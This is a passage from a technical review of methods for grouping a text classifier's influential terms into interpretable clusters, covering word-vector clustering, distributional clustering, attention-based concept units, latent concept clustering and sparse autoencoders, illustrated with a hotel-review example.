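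The top fifteen terms for the opinion class include "monday", "tuesday", "wednesday" and "thursday". General word vectors would put these four weekdays in one cluster, but the cluster wouldn't explain why the classifier associates weekdays with opinion. General vectors also average over all the ways people use a word, and they often place opposites close together, since "clean" and "dirty" both fit in "the room was very ___". Opposites cause less trouble here than one might expect, because they seldom appear on the same class's list.

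Jalali, Zhou and Yu (2023), in *Multi-resolution Interpretation and Diagnostics Tool for Natural Language Classifiers*, also use outside resources, but they define the groups in advance instead of using a clustering algorithm. For gender, they compare each top term with a set of male words ("man", "he", "sir") and a set of female words ("woman", "she", "madam"), and flag the term if its average similarities to the two sets differ by more than 0.1. They also group terms by part of speech and by sentiment, which they look up in a published word list.

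They tried this on a small neural network trained to tell complaints from praise in Yelp reviews of restaurants, hotels and beauty businesses. The network's real list for hotel complaints resembles the invented one in this report, with "rude", "dirty", "smell" and "not" near the top and "refund" and "ignored" further down. When the team trained a separate model on hotel reviews alone, the gender comparison found the first names Tina, Natalie and Jennifer among the words for praise. Such names are weak grounds for judging a hotel and could introduce bias. Predefined groups let the analyst check directly for problems like this one, but they reveal only what someone thought to look for, which removes part of the reason to automate.

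The sentiment check shows how an outside resource can mislead. Of the top 100 complaint words that the published list covers, it classes only "refund" as positive. The word may be positive in general English, but in a hotel review it usually means something went wrong.

Jalali and colleagues also compared each term with the ten highest-ranked words for complaints and the ten for praise. Nearly all the leading complaint words were more similar to the complaint set. This is weaker evidence of coherence than it seems, because the comparison words came from the same ranking, so the team compared some words with a set that contained them. The exceptions are more informative, and included "undercooked", "smell" and "management", as well as place names such as Orlando, Atlanta and Boston further down the hotel list for praise.

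### Similar position in the classifier's own embedding space

An analyst can find out whether a classifier treats "refund" as bad news by using vectors from the classifier itself. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that takes this approach and goes from predictions to named clusters without anyone judging individual terms. The system classifies images, but its classifier takes only text as input. A multimodal language model writes several captions for each photograph, software replaces any class names with a neutral phrase such as "the object", and a fine-tuned RoBERTa model, a variant of BERT, predicts the class from the captions.

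To extract the clusters, the team starts with the training images that the classifier got right. They score each token by gradient times embedding, taking the absolute value of each product before adding, so the score measures how strongly a token affects the class but not in which direction. They rescale the scores in each caption to add up to 1 and add together the scores for the pieces of any split word. They then score each run of consecutive words by adding up its words' scores. The team drops filler such as "image" and "appears", trims stop words from the ends, and keeps the highest-scoring phrases in each caption, as long as no two overlap by more than half.

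These scores serve only to propose phrases. The team measures a phrase's importance by erasure, recording the fall in the raw score for the correct class and counting any rise as 0:

$$\Delta(p) = \max\bigl(0,\; z(\text{caption}) - z(\text{caption without } p)\bigr)$$

Counting rises as 0 removes any phrase that the unsigned scores proposed even though it counted against the correct class.

The team then runs each phrase through the trained classifier on its own and takes the vector from which the final layer would compute the class scores. Within each class, an algorithm called HDBSCAN looks for regions where these vectors are packed more closely than in their surroundings. It makes a cluster of each region and marks isolated phrases as noise. A further step merges clusters whose centres are close or whose phrases share words. The phrase nearest the centre becomes the cluster label, so the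 label is always something the classifier actually read. The cluster's importance is the sum of its members' scores:

$$S(G) = \sum_{p \in G} \Delta(p)$$

Because $S(G)$ is a sum, a large cluster can rank highly even if each of its phrases has little effect. The sum can also count evidence twice. In a caption about a bird's "red crown patch", the phrases "red crown" and "crown patch" overlap by half, so both may be kept, and both scores include the effect of "crown". Like other totals of erasure scores, $S(G)$ can rank clusters, but it doesn't give each cluster's share of the evidence.

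The team compared its concepts with those of two earlier systems on photographs of 200 bird species. VLG-CBM uses a list of concepts that a language model proposes, and HybridCBM adds learned concepts to such a list.

| System | Purity | Separation | Semantics |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLG-CBM | 0.52 | 0.07 | 0.86 |
| HybridCBM | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.46 |
| Caption Bottleneck Models | 0.52 | 0.16 | 0.92 |

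Purity is the cosine similarity between the average vector of a class's concepts and the vector of the class name. Separation measures how far apart the classes' average vectors are, and HybridCBM scores highly on it partly because its training pushes concepts apart. Semantics is the share of concepts that GPT-3.5, an older language model, judged to be associated with their class.

Cagliyan and colleagues also replaced the original concepts in VLG-CBM with their own. With about five concepts in use per class, accuracy rose by 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points on three data sets. In another test, they added the top concept of the correct class to each caption for the 20 classes that the classifier most often got wrong. Accuracy rose by 12 to 14 points.

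These results are good evidence that the extracted phrases are relevant to their classes, but they hardly test the clustering. None of the comparisons includes the same phrases without clustering, and GPT-3.5 judged whether a phrase suits a species, not whether the phrases in a cluster belong together. Adding a clue that strongly suggests the right answer should also raise accuracy, however the clues are grouped.

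Clustering phrases by the vectors passed to the final layer is also questionable, because those vectors mix what a phrase means with what it predicts. The final layer computes each class score as a weighted sum of the numbers in the vector, so training tends to bring phrases that indicate the same class closer together. For example, "red crown" and "short thick bill" may end up as neighbours because both indicate the same species.

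*Trusting deep learning natural-language models via local and global explanations* (Ventura, Greco and colleagues, 2022) describes T-EBAnO, a tool that clusters the words of one document at a time. For BERT, it adds up each token's vectors from the last four of twelve layers, averages the pieces of split words, and compresses the result to fewer numbers. It then runs K-means, which places $K$ centres so that words lie as close as possible to their nearest centre, and assigns every word to one of them. Because the vectors depend on context, "cold" in "cold shower" and "cold" in "cold beer" can fall into different clusters.

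T-EBAnO measures a cluster's influence by deleting all its words at once. If the probability of the predicted class is $p$ before the deletion and $q$ after it, the influence is

$$\text{nPIR} = \frac{x}{1 + |x|}, \qquad x = (p - q)\left(\frac{p}{q} + \frac{q}{p}\right)$$

nPIR stands for normalised perturbation influence relation, and its value lies between −1 and 1. A fall from 0.9 to 0.3 gives $x = 2$ and an nPIR of 0.67. Deleting a whole cluster at once has an advantage over adding up the effects of deleting each word separately when the words can substitute for one another, as "filthy" and "dirty" did earlier.

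In 75% of 400 film reviews, at least one embedding cluster had an nPIR of 0.5 or more. Deleting one part of speech at a time reached that threshold in 33% of reviews, and deleting one sentence at a time in 22%. The clusters also reached an nPIR of 0.9 with fewer words than random groups of words did, even though there were at least five times as many random groups as clusters. This suggests that terms close together in the classifier's embedding space influence its prediction jointly.

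Terms that jointly influence a prediction don't necessarily share a meaning. In one negative review, the chosen cluster was what Ventura and colleagues call "an apparently random pool of words". In another, it consisted of two occurrences of "there", and deleting them changed the prediction from negative to positive. A summary made of such clusters might describe the classifier accurately but be unreadable.

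To describe a whole corpus, T-EBAnO takes the most influential cluster in each document, assigns the cluster's nPIR to every word in it, and adds up each word's scores. In one short review, the cluster was "was", "awful", "bad" and "movie", so "movie" received the same score as "awful". This probably helps explain why "film" and "movie" scored higher than "good" and "great" for positive reviews. The corpus-level result is a ranked list of words, which an analyst would still have to cluster.

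### Similar association with the classes

A third approach groups terms only by the classes they occur in, regardless of what they mean. Baker and McCallum developed it in the 1990s, in *Distributional Clustering of Words for Text Classification*, to make classifiers smaller. If "puck" and "goalie" occur only in posts about hockey, a classifier that sorts posts by sport can treat them as the same term.

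The method describes each word $w$ by its class distribution $P(C \mid w)$, the proportion of its occurrences that fall in each class. In a collection of posts from 20 newsgroups, "tire" and "steering" both occurred mostly in the groups on cars and motorcycles. The method put them in one cluster with "honda", "throttle" and "rust".

The cost of merging words $a$ and $b$ is

$$P(a)\,D\bigl(P(C \mid a)\,\|\,P(C \mid a \vee b)\bigr) + P(b)\,D\bigl(P(C \mid b)\,\|\,P(C \mid a \vee b)\bigr)$$

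where $P(C \mid a \vee b)$ is the class distribution of the two words pooled. The function $D$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how badly one distribution stands in for another:

$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_c p_c \log_2 \frac{p_c}{q_c}$$

The penalty for a merger is the mutual information it loses. Mutual information is the average amount by which knowing the word reduces uncertainty about the class.

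To apply this to the hotel classifier, an analyst would count the classes that the classifier predicts, since the labels in the data describe the reviews and not the classifier. Suppose that 36 of the 40 occurrences of "dirty" are in reviews it flags as complaints. "Smell" is more mixed, because guests also praise the smell of fresh bread, and only 12 of its 20 occurrences are in flagged reviews. Pooled, the words have 48 of 60 occurrences in flagged reviews, or 80%. The two divergences are

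$$D_{\text{dirty}} = 0.9 \log_2 \tfrac{0.9}{0.8} + 0.1 \log_2 \tfrac{0.1}{0.2} \approx 0.053$$

$$D_{\text{smell}} = 0.6 \log_2 \tfrac{0.6}{0.8} + 0.4 \log_2 \tfrac{0.4}{0.2} \approx 0.151$$

"Dirty" accounts for two thirds of the occurrences and "smell" for one third, so the loss is about 0.086 bits per occurrence. Uncertainty about the class averages 0.636 bits if we know which of the two words occurred and 0.722 bits if we know only that one of them did.

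Now suppose that 27 of the 30 occurrences of "rude" are in flagged reviews. That is 90%, the same as for "dirty", so merging the two loses nothing. By this measure, "dirty" belongs with "rude" rather than "smell", which matches the auditor's view but is the opposite of what the hotel manager would want.

Baker and McCallum build the clusters greedily. They rank the vocabulary by mutual information with the class and start with the top $M$ words as separate clusters. They then repeatedly merge the pair whose merger loses the least information and add the next word. Dhillon, Mallela and Kumar, in *Enhanced Word Clustering for Hierarchical Text Classification*, work from the top down. Their algorithm reduces the total information lost at each step until it can reduce it no further, which makes words within a cluster as alike as possible and the clusters as different as possible. It gave higher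 accuracy than merging from the bottom up, especially with few clusters.

Clusters of this kind preserve much of the information a simple classifier uses. On the newsgroup posts, Baker and McCallum reduced 62,258 words to 50 clusters, and accuracy fell only from 84.2% to 82.1%. With 1,200 clusters, accuracy was 85.7%, higher than with the full set of words. However, their classifier was naive Bayes, which treats each word as separate evidence regardless of its context. A language model can respond differently to two words that have the same class distribution.

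The clusters are easier for people to interpret when the classifier has many classes. With 20 newsgroups, each word has a profile of 20 proportions, and words with the same profile usually share a subject. One cluster contains "bike", "yamaha", "harley" and "wheelie". In a hotel classifier with two classes, each word's profile is a single proportion, so the clusters group terms only by strength of association.

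Rare words are a problem here, as in a ranking by mean score, because a word that occurs only once, in a flagged review, joins the strongest group. Baker and McCallum acknowledge that their method preserves bad estimates along with good ones. On noisy web pages, clustering worked better after they cut the vocabulary to the 500 most informative words. Starting from a top-k list with a minimum frequency provides a similar safeguard.

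### How the settings change the clusters

After choosing a similarity measure, the analyst still has to decide how many clusters to form, whether a term can be left out of all of them, and how similar two clusters must be to merge.

The number of clusters matters most when the list is short. Suppose the remaining hotel terms occur in flagged reviews at these rates: "stained" and "ignored" 90% of the time, "refund" 80%, "not" 60% and "monday" five times out of eight. Grouping the terms by class association into three clusters puts "dirty", "rude", "stained" and "ignored" in one, "smell", "not" and "monday" in another, and "refund" on its own. With only two clusters, "refund" has to join one of the other groups. Merging it with the strong complaint words loses a total of about 1.2 bits over all the occurrences involved, and merging it with the mixed words loses about 2.8, so it goes with the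 strong complaint words.

T-EBAnO chooses $K$, the number of clusters, by the effect on the prediction. It tries every value from 2 to about the square root of the number of words plus 1, and it scores each cluster as 0.6 times its nPIR plus 0.4 times the share of the document's words that lie outside it. For one nine-word sentence, the best cluster scored 0.861 when $K$ was 2 and contained three words. When $K$ was 3, the best cluster scored 0.911 and contained two words, so the tool chose three clusters. The weights of 0.6 and 0.4 favour influence over brevity, and different weights could produce different clusters.

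Algorithms also differ in whether they have a noise category. K-means and distributional clustering have none, so "monday" must go in some cluster, and whoever names that cluster will be tempted to find a reason for including it. HDBSCAN can leave it out, but it can also leave out terms that people would group. If the analyst sets the minimum cluster size at three, "rude" and "ignored" can't form a staff cluster by themselves, however close they are. A strict noise rule keeps strays out of the clusters, but the clusters then cover little of the list.

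To see the effect of the merging threshold, suppose that general word vectors give these cosines for the hotel terms:

| Pair | Cosine |
|---|---|
| dirty, stained | 0.55 |
| dirty, smell | 0.50 |
| smell, stained | 0.45 |
| rude, ignored | 0.35 |
| average between the cleanliness words and the staff words | 0.22 |

All other cosines are below 0.15. The algorithm merges two groups if the average cosine between their members reaches the threshold. At a threshold of 0.4 there is one cluster, for cleanliness, with three terms. At 0.3 the staff cluster also appears. At 0.2 the two merge into a single cluster, perhaps best labelled "bad experience". It contains the same five terms as the two clusters at 0.3 but loses the distinction the manager cares about.

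The choice of algorithm also affects the clusters. *Bridging Text and Knowledge* (del Águila Escobar, Suárez-Figueroa and colleagues, 2025) grouped short statements extracted from news articles and product reviews. Hierarchical clustering, which merges items step by step, gave more relevant groups, while spectral clustering, which partitions a network of similarities, gave better coverage.

Repeating a clustering also takes more care than the case for automation suggests. K-means and top-down distributional clustering both stop at the first arrangement they can't improve, so different starting points may lead to different clusters. Dhillon and Guan, in *Information Theoretic Clustering of Sparse Co-Occurrence Data*, found that sparse data can trap the top-down method in poor arrangements, and they added a search step to escape them. An analyst can run the algorithm from several starting points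 and report which terms change clusters. Publishing the settings is just as necessary. The paper on Caption Bottleneck Models gives neither HDBSCAN's settings nor the merging threshold, so anyone reproducing the clusters has to look for these values in the team's code.

### The hotel terms under each kind of similarity

The table groups the eight terms by each kind of similarity, using a threshold of 0.3 for general meaning and three clusters for class association. The middle row needs further assumptions, because nobody can work out the terms' positions inside a classifier from the words alone. Suppose that many training reviews describe a guest who phoned on Monday, got no answer and asked for a refund, and that the classifier has learned to represent "monday", "ignored" and "refund" in similar ways. Suppose also that "rude" lies near "dirty" and "stained" because all three are blunt adjectives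 that nearly determine the class.

| Similarity | Clusters | On their own |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning in general text | dirty, smell, stained; rude, ignored | refund, not, monday |
| Position inside the classifier | dirty, stained, rude; refund, ignored, monday | smell, not |
| Association with the classes | dirty, stained, rude, ignored; smell, not, monday | refund |

Clustering the terms by general meaning produces the manager's clusters and leaves "monday" as a stray. Clustering by position inside the classifier reveals a pattern that neither the manager nor the auditor had in mind, and "monday" plausibly fits it. Clustering by class association separates strong evidence from weak, which is useful to the auditor, but it groups "smell" with "not", and no sensible label fits both. "Dirty" and "stained" are the only terms that share a cluster in every row.

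## The case for taking clusters from inside the classifier

A top-k list merges occurrences of a term that a classifier may treat differently. In the hotel list, "smell" is a single entry, whether guests wrote about a blocked drain or burnt food in the restaurant. People who sort the list, and algorithms that use general word vectors, then group these entries by meanings taken from outside the classifier. Clustering terms by the classifier's own vectors stays closer to the classifier, but the analyst still has to decide how close two vectors must be to count as similar.

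An analyst can instead start from the quantities a classifier computes between the input words and the prediction. If some of these quantities each respond to one recognisable kind of evidence, they are the natural clusters, and words only illustrate them. The analyst can also switch one off and see whether the prediction changes, as Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues did with the 30 features of their convolutional networks.

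BERT has no such short list of features. Its standard version represents each token with 768 numbers, and a single number often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers have tried to address this by building readable units into the classifier, by clustering its vectors for words in context, and by training a second network to split its vectors into parts.

### Building the clusters into the classifier

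*Corpus-level and Concept-based Explanations for Interpretable Document Classification* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduces the Abstraction-Aggregation Network, which sorts words into clusters as it classifies. An encoder such as BERT first produces a vector $h_t$ for each token $t$. Classifiers commonly combine these vectors by attention, which gives each token a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and takes the weighted average. The Abstraction-Aggregation Network applies attention in two layers.

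The abstraction layer contains $K$ attention units, each with a vector $g_k$ that it learns in training. Unit $k$ gives token $t$ the weight

$$\alpha_{k,t} = \frac{\exp(g_k \cdot h_t)}{\sum_{\tau} \exp(g_k \cdot h_\tau)}$$

Tokens whose vectors align with $g_k$ get most of the weight, so $g_k$ acts as the centre of a cluster. The unit's output is the weighted average $v_k = \sum_t \alpha_{k,t} h_t$. The aggregation layer then gives each unit a weight $\beta_k$, and these weights also add up to 1. The document vector is $\sum_k \beta_k v_k$, and the final layers compute the class from it.

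Nothing so far stops all the units from attending to the same words. Shi and colleagues therefore add a diversity penalty to the training objective:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{div}} = \frac{1}{K}\,\lVert A^\top A - I \rVert_F$$

Each column of $A$ holds one unit's token weights, $I$ is the identity matrix, and the double bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared entries. For a review with four tokens and a network with two units, the penalty is 0.71 if both units put all their weight on "dirty", and 0.56 if both spread their weight evenly over the four tokens. The penalty is 0 only when each unit puts all its weight on a different token, such as "dirty" for one and "rude" for the other.

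The aggregation layer could also learn to give most units almost no weight. To discourage this, the team uses dropout, which randomly sets some of the aggregation weights to zero during training. Without dropout, one unit took 82% of the weight for sports articles, and the clusters became less coherent; one included "offensive", "eli", "bird" and "doping". But if the dropout rate is high, units learn to substitute for one another and their clusters become less distinct.

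Shi and colleagues trained a network with ten units and a dropout rate of 0.02 on news articles in five categories. A unit's score for a category reflects its average aggregation weight in the articles that the network assigned to that category. To rank a unit's keywords, the team adds up the attention each word receives from the unit and divides the total by the word's number of occurrences plus a constant. The constant keeps very rare words from the top, making the method a compromise between ranking by sum and ranking by mean. The table shows the clusters for business, with some of each unit's ten keywords.

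| Unit | Score | Some of its keywords | Interpretation by Shi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.173 | inc, corp, massachusetts, ltd | corporations |
| 1 | 0.168 | economy, retailer, company, airline | general business terms |
| 7 | 0.151 | biotechnology, banking, mortgage, economic | economy and finance |
| 6 | 0.124 | economic, banking, insurance, housing | economy and finance |
| 4 | 0.107 | financial, economic, banking, securities | economy and finance |
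| 9 | 0.086 | cambridge, washington, detroit, tokyo | locations |
| 5 | 0.056 | dashes, itunes, inc, corp, llc | not quite meaningful |
| 2 | 0.054 | economist, executive, spokesman, analyst | occupations |
| 3 | 0.026 | dashes, a bracket, the, ob | not quite meaningful |
| 10 | 0.000 | a dash, comment, search, guitarist | not quite meaningful |

The scores add up to 0.945. Units 5, 3 and 10, which Shi and colleagues could not interpret, account for 0.082 of that, or about 9%. The clusters they could interpret account for the other 91%. The 9% depends on judging unit 5 uninterpretable. Its keywords include "inc", "corp" and "llc", and a reader who labelled it as corporations would put the uninterpretable share at 3%.

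Some of the seven readable clusters also overlap. "Banking" and "economic" are keywords of units 7, 6 and 4, and the three lists of ten keywords contain only 20 different words. Together these units hold 40% of the total score, and most readers would probably merge them. The diversity penalty can't prevent this overlap because it only compares units within one document. Two units can attend to different words in every article and still end up with the same vocabulary across the corpus.

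These percentages are shares of attention, not attribution. An attention weight has no sign, so a unit with a high score may push articles towards the business category, away from it, or neither way. Although 91% of the network's attention goes to readable clusters, this doesn't show how much of the evidence for "business" they supply.

The sports clusters better support the idea that the units have meanings of their own. All categories share the same ten units. Unit 2 collects "economist" and "executive" in business, and "coach", "manager" and "referee" in sports. Unit 9 collects place names in both. Units 5, 3 and 10 are again mostly punctuation and fragments.

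Building the clusters into the classifier reduced accuracy only slightly. With BERT as the encoder, the network scored 92.1% on news, 92.1% on film reviews and 93.6% on beauty products, compared with 92.3%, 92.6% and 93.7% with ordinary attention. With Longformer, an encoder for longer texts, accuracy fell by 0.4 to 0.9 percentage points. A simple classifier that used only the most attended words made the same prediction as the network about 85% of the time.

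### Clustering words in context

An analyst who can't rebuild the classifier can cluster the vectors it already produces. *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models* (Yu, Dalvi and colleagues, 2024) does this with LACOAT (Latent Concept Attribution). As in T-EBAnO, occurrences of one word can fall into different clusters. The paper's example is "trump", which can be a verb, a family name or part of the name of a tower.

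LACOAT first collects vectors from one layer of the classifier as it reads the training data. The team leaves out words with fewer than five occurrences and samples up to 20 occurrences of each remaining word. An algorithm starts with every occurrence as its own cluster and repeatedly merges the pair $A$ and $B$ with the lowest cost

$$\frac{|A|\,|B|}{|A| + |B|}\,\lVert \bar a - \bar b \rVert^2$$

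where $\bar a$ and $\bar b$ are the clusters' average vectors. This is the amount by which the merger increases the total squared distance of vectors from their cluster averages. The team stops at 400 clusters for film reviews and 600 for toxic comments.

To explain a new prediction, LACOAT scores the tokens with integrated gradients and keeps the highest-scoring ones that together make up half of the attribution. A logistic regression model trained on the clustered vectors assigns each of these tokens to a cluster. ChatGPT then describes what the text and the cluster have in common. The prompt leaves out the predicted class because in trials ChatGPT justified whatever label it was given, right or wrong.

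LACOAT explains one document at a time, but an analyst could extend it to a corpus by adding up the attribution scores of the occurrences in each cluster. In the hotel corpus, "smell" might then contribute 6 of its 8 points to a cluster about bathrooms and 2 to one about food. Neither hand sorting nor word vectors could split the total like this once the occurrences were merged into one entry.

The choice of layer determines what such a cluster contains. In the lowest layer of a RoBERTa model for film reviews, the most influential token of one negative review fell into a cluster of comparatives and superlatives, both positive and negative. Halfway up the model, the cluster consisted of negative adjectives and adverbs. In the last layer, the most influential token was the classification token, a marker that is added to each text and whose vector summarises the whole text. The clusters in that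 layer group sentences, so they can't be used directly as clusters of terms.

Clusters in the last layer also tend to reproduce the classes. In 95% of RoBERTa's clusters and 78% of BERT's, at least nine tenths of the members came from reviews with the same sentiment. The clusters in Caption Bottleneck Models may have the same weakness.

Yu and colleagues tested whether the clusters matter by subtracting the average vector of a text's most influential cluster from the vector of its classification token. For comparison, they subtracted random vectors of the same length.

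| Task | Predictions changed by removing the cluster | Predictions changed by a random vector |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | 43.98% | 0.14% |
| Toxic comments | 46.44% | 0.13% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 8.83% | 0.55% |

The effect is large for the first two tasks, but random vectors are a weak control because many directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions barely affect the class. When most clusters contain a single sentiment, subtracting the average of many negative reviews should make a review look less negative even if the cluster has no more specific meaning. Subtracting the average of another cluster with the same sentiment would be a better control.

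Assigning new tokens to clusters is another source of error. The logistic regression assigned held-out vectors from BERT's last layer to the right cluster 68% of the time for film reviews and 84% for part-of-speech tagging. The right cluster was among the five highest-ranked clusters 94% and 99% of the time, respectively, so many of the errors are probably confusions between neighbouring clusters.

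Four annotators judged explanations of 50 predictions. In their combined ratings, the cluster helped them understand the prediction in 44 cases and made no difference in six. ChatGPT's description helped in only 17 cases, including one of the 22 where the classifier was wrong. For those 22, ChatGPT mostly reported no relation between the text and the cluster, which could warn of an error but doesn't explain it.

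*Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (Garg, Yu and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from an overlapping team, gives a less favourable picture of LACOAT's clusters. Its method replaces the clustering step with a codebook, which is a fixed number of learned vectors. The method maps each token in a lower layer to one of these vectors, and training adjusts the vectors to help a decoder reconstruct a higher layer.

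The team showed 14 annotators word clouds for 19 film reviews, without the reviews themselves, and asked which sentiment the classifier had predicted. They were right 78% of the time with the codebook and 54% with LACOAT's clustering method, the latter little better than chance. Nineteen reviews is a small sample, and the test measures whether a cloud reveals the class, so a cloud of miscellaneous praise would do well without having a theme.

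The codebook separates occurrences of the same word by context. "Entertainment" in a negative review maps to a vector with 91% of its tokens from negative reviews, while in a positive review it maps to another vector with 97% of its tokens from positive ones. The evidence is mixed on whether codebook vectors influence predictions more than clusters do. Across 12 combinations of model and data set, removing the codebook vector reduced accuracy the most in five, and removing the cluster did so in three.

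### Splitting the vectors with a sparse autoencoder

Clustering puts each vector in one group, even though a vector for a whole review may reflect dirt, rudeness and a refused refund at once. A sparse autoencoder can represent all three. It is a small network that an analyst trains to copy another model's vectors by way of a hidden layer:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}} h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}} z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

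Here $h$ is the original vector, $\hat h$ is the copy, and the entries of $z$ are called features. Training minimises the squared difference between $h$ and $\hat h$, while $\sigma$ or an added penalty keeps most features at zero. In the TopK version, $\sigma$ keeps only the $k$ largest values. Each vector becomes a sum of a few directions, the columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$, and researchers hope that each direction has a single meaning.

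*Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) applies this to a BERT classifier of news articles. The autoencoder has 6,144 features, and eight can be active for any one token. One feature responds to the first number in a sports score, another to mentions of hostages, and another to two Nintendo games consoles.

Thousands of features are too many for a summary, and most may have nothing to do with the classes. *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification* (Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with ClassifSAE. This method trains the autoencoder on the one vector per text that the classifier uses to make its decision, and reserves a small block of features for a second, simple classifier. The second classifier must reproduce the original model's predictions from the reserved features alone, so training concentrates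 the information relevant to the decision in those features. The other features only help reconstruct the vector.

A further penalty stops features from activating on nearly every text. It applies when a feature is active in more than 50 of the 500 texts in a training batch, and it grows with the excess. At the end of training, the team keeps up to 20 reserved features as concepts and sets the rest to zero.

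The team compared ClassifSAE with a plain sparse autoencoder on seven language models and four data sets. The table gives averages over the data sets for the smallest and largest models.

| Model and method | Predictions preserved | Predictions changed by removing a concept | Similarity of texts | Share of texts in which a concept is active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, plain | 97.4% | 2.0% | 0.31 | 20.4% |
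| BERT, ClassifSAE | 97.7% | 9.9% | 0.45 | 9.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, plain | 88.9% | 16.0% | 0.07 | 41.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ClassifSAE | 96.4% | 17.6% | 0.37 | 10.1% |

The first column of figures gives the share of texts whose predicted class stays the same when the copy built from the concepts replaces the original vector. The second column counts only texts in which the removed concept was active. ClassifSAE did better than the plain autoencoder on the second measure for six of the seven models, although HI-Concept, a method that trains concepts to have large effects, reached 29.7% on BERT.

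The similarity column measures how alike the texts that activate a concept are, according to a separate language model. ClassifSAE scored higher than the plain autoencoder for every model. The activation penalty probably explains some of that advantage, since a concept activated by a tenth of the texts can be more uniform than one activated by two fifths. The measure also compares whole texts, so texts that share a subject could score high even if the concept has no single meaning.

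One misclassified article shows what the method can add to a list of words. A Pythia model put a report on Lithuania's basketball victory over the United States in the "world" category instead of "sports". Three concepts were active, two associated with sports and one with world news. Integrated gradients traced the activation of the world news concept to "(AFP) AFP", a news agency's tag. An annotator sorting a top-k list might have put "AFP" under "none" and missed its part in the error.

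Two studies from 2026 use sparse autoencoders to look for such problems systematically. Kerrigan and colleagues rank features by the errors that accompany them. For example, an analyst can find the features with the highest share of articles that the classifier labelled business but that belong to science and technology. A highly ranked feature can accompany an error without causing it.

In *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable*, Mu and Chen (2026) go further and remove suspect features from the classifier. Their models predict from hospital discharge notes whether a patient will die within 30 days. A language model labels each feature three times, and they suppress a feature only if it is labelled every time as a trace of formatting or anonymisation with no bearing on mortality. They then train the later layers on the corrected vectors.

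In one version of ClinicalBERT, this raised the chance of ranking a patient who died above one who survived from 83.2% to 85.8%. Deleting the visible formatting from the notes before training raised it to 85.5%, so most of the gain on this measure didn't require access to the model's internals. Deleting the formatting was less consistent on other measures and models.

Mu and Chen also give each feature an attribution score:

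$$A_j = \sum_t z_{t,j}\,\bigl(\nabla_t s \cdot d_j\bigr)$$

Here $z_{t,j}$ is the activation of feature $j$ at token $t$, $d_j$ is the feature's direction, and $\nabla_t s$ is the gradient of the raw class score with respect to the token's vector. The resulting score is gradient times input, with features in place of embeddings. It has a sign, unlike the attention scores of Shi and colleagues. Palliative care averaged +0.18, towards a prediction of death, and walking independently averaged −0.29. On 30 documents, the scores ranked features in almost the same order as removing them did, with a rank correlation of 0.976. But the scores lack completeness, so they can't be used to calculate a percentage of all the evidence.

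### Whether the units belong to the classifier

Some of these methods explain a classifier other than the one in use. Putting an Abstraction-Aggregation Network on top of BERT and retraining it produces a new classifier, which may rely on different words even if its accuracy is similar. An organisation still choosing a classifier could deploy the new one, since its accuracy is less than a percentage point lower, but this doesn't help an auditor who must explain decisions already made. Mu and Chen change their model on purpose, so their feature scores describe the corrected model.

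LACOAT and ClassifSAE leave the classifier unchanged, but their units come from a clustering algorithm or a second network (a sparse autoencoder). An autoencoder's features can change when it is retrained. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders with 131,000 features on part of a Llama model and found that runs differing only in their random starting values shared just 30% of their features. If the features were the ones the classifier computes with, retraining should produce the same set. They conclude that the features are a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than a complete list of what the model uses.

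Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) raise a more basic doubt in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*: an autoencoder can do well on tests of interpretability and of targeted changes to a model's behaviour without having found the model's own features. They kept parts of some autoencoders at or near their random starting values and compared them with fully trained ones. The restricted versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for the fully trained ones, and 0.73 against 0.72 for targeted changes.

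The team also built artificial data from 3,200 known features. In the more realistic of two versions, TopK autoencoders recovered 43% of the features, while three other kinds recovered 7% to 9%. This is somewhat reassuring, because ClassifSAE and the tool by Kerrigan and colleagues both use TopK. However, Paulo and Belrose found that TopK features vary more between runs than features from an older design.

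In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) offer a partial reply. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders on GPT-2, an early language model, and counted a feature as recurring in another run if that run had a feature whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7. The average feature recurred in about 75% of the other runs. Features that nearly always recurred carried most of the information GPT-2 needed to predict the next word, and removing them did more harm than removing four times as many unstable features. The unstable features responded mostly to surface details such as word fragments.

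An analyst could therefore train several autoencoders and keep only the features that recur. None of these studies tried this on a fine-tuned classifier, and Le Bail and colleagues used a single random seed, so the stability of ClassifSAE's 20 concepts is unknown. Removing a feature is still a fair test of its influence, even if another run would have divided the same information differently.

### Naming the units

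A unit inside the classifier has no name, so people or language models have to supply one from words or examples. *Interpreto* (2025), a software library for explaining language models, makes naming a separate step after extracting concepts. Shi and colleagues named their units from keywords. Le Bail and colleagues display each concept as a word cloud and have GPT-4 choose two keywords from the 20 texts that most activate the concept, which gives names such as "Cybersecurity-Spam". Naming brings back an idea of meaning from outside the classifier, which these methods were supposed to avoid.

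Disagreement over a unit's name does less damage here than in hand sorting, because the name can't change which occurrences belong to the unit or what happens when an analyst removes the unit. If two people disagree about whether unit 5 means "corporations" or nothing, its score is still 0.056. This no longer holds when people use the names to choose which units to act on, as Mu and Chen do. Their three labelling runs agreed well, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.75 to 0.81 for spotting formatting traces, but all three came from the same language model, and no clinician checked the labels.

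Analysts can also test a feature's name on new text. The tool by Kerrigan and colleagues lets users type a sentence and see whether a feature responds. In a trial with five doctoral students, some features had no clear meaning, and others were hard to trigger on purpose. Even a snippet copied from the examples could produce a different response, because the feature also depended on the rest of the article.

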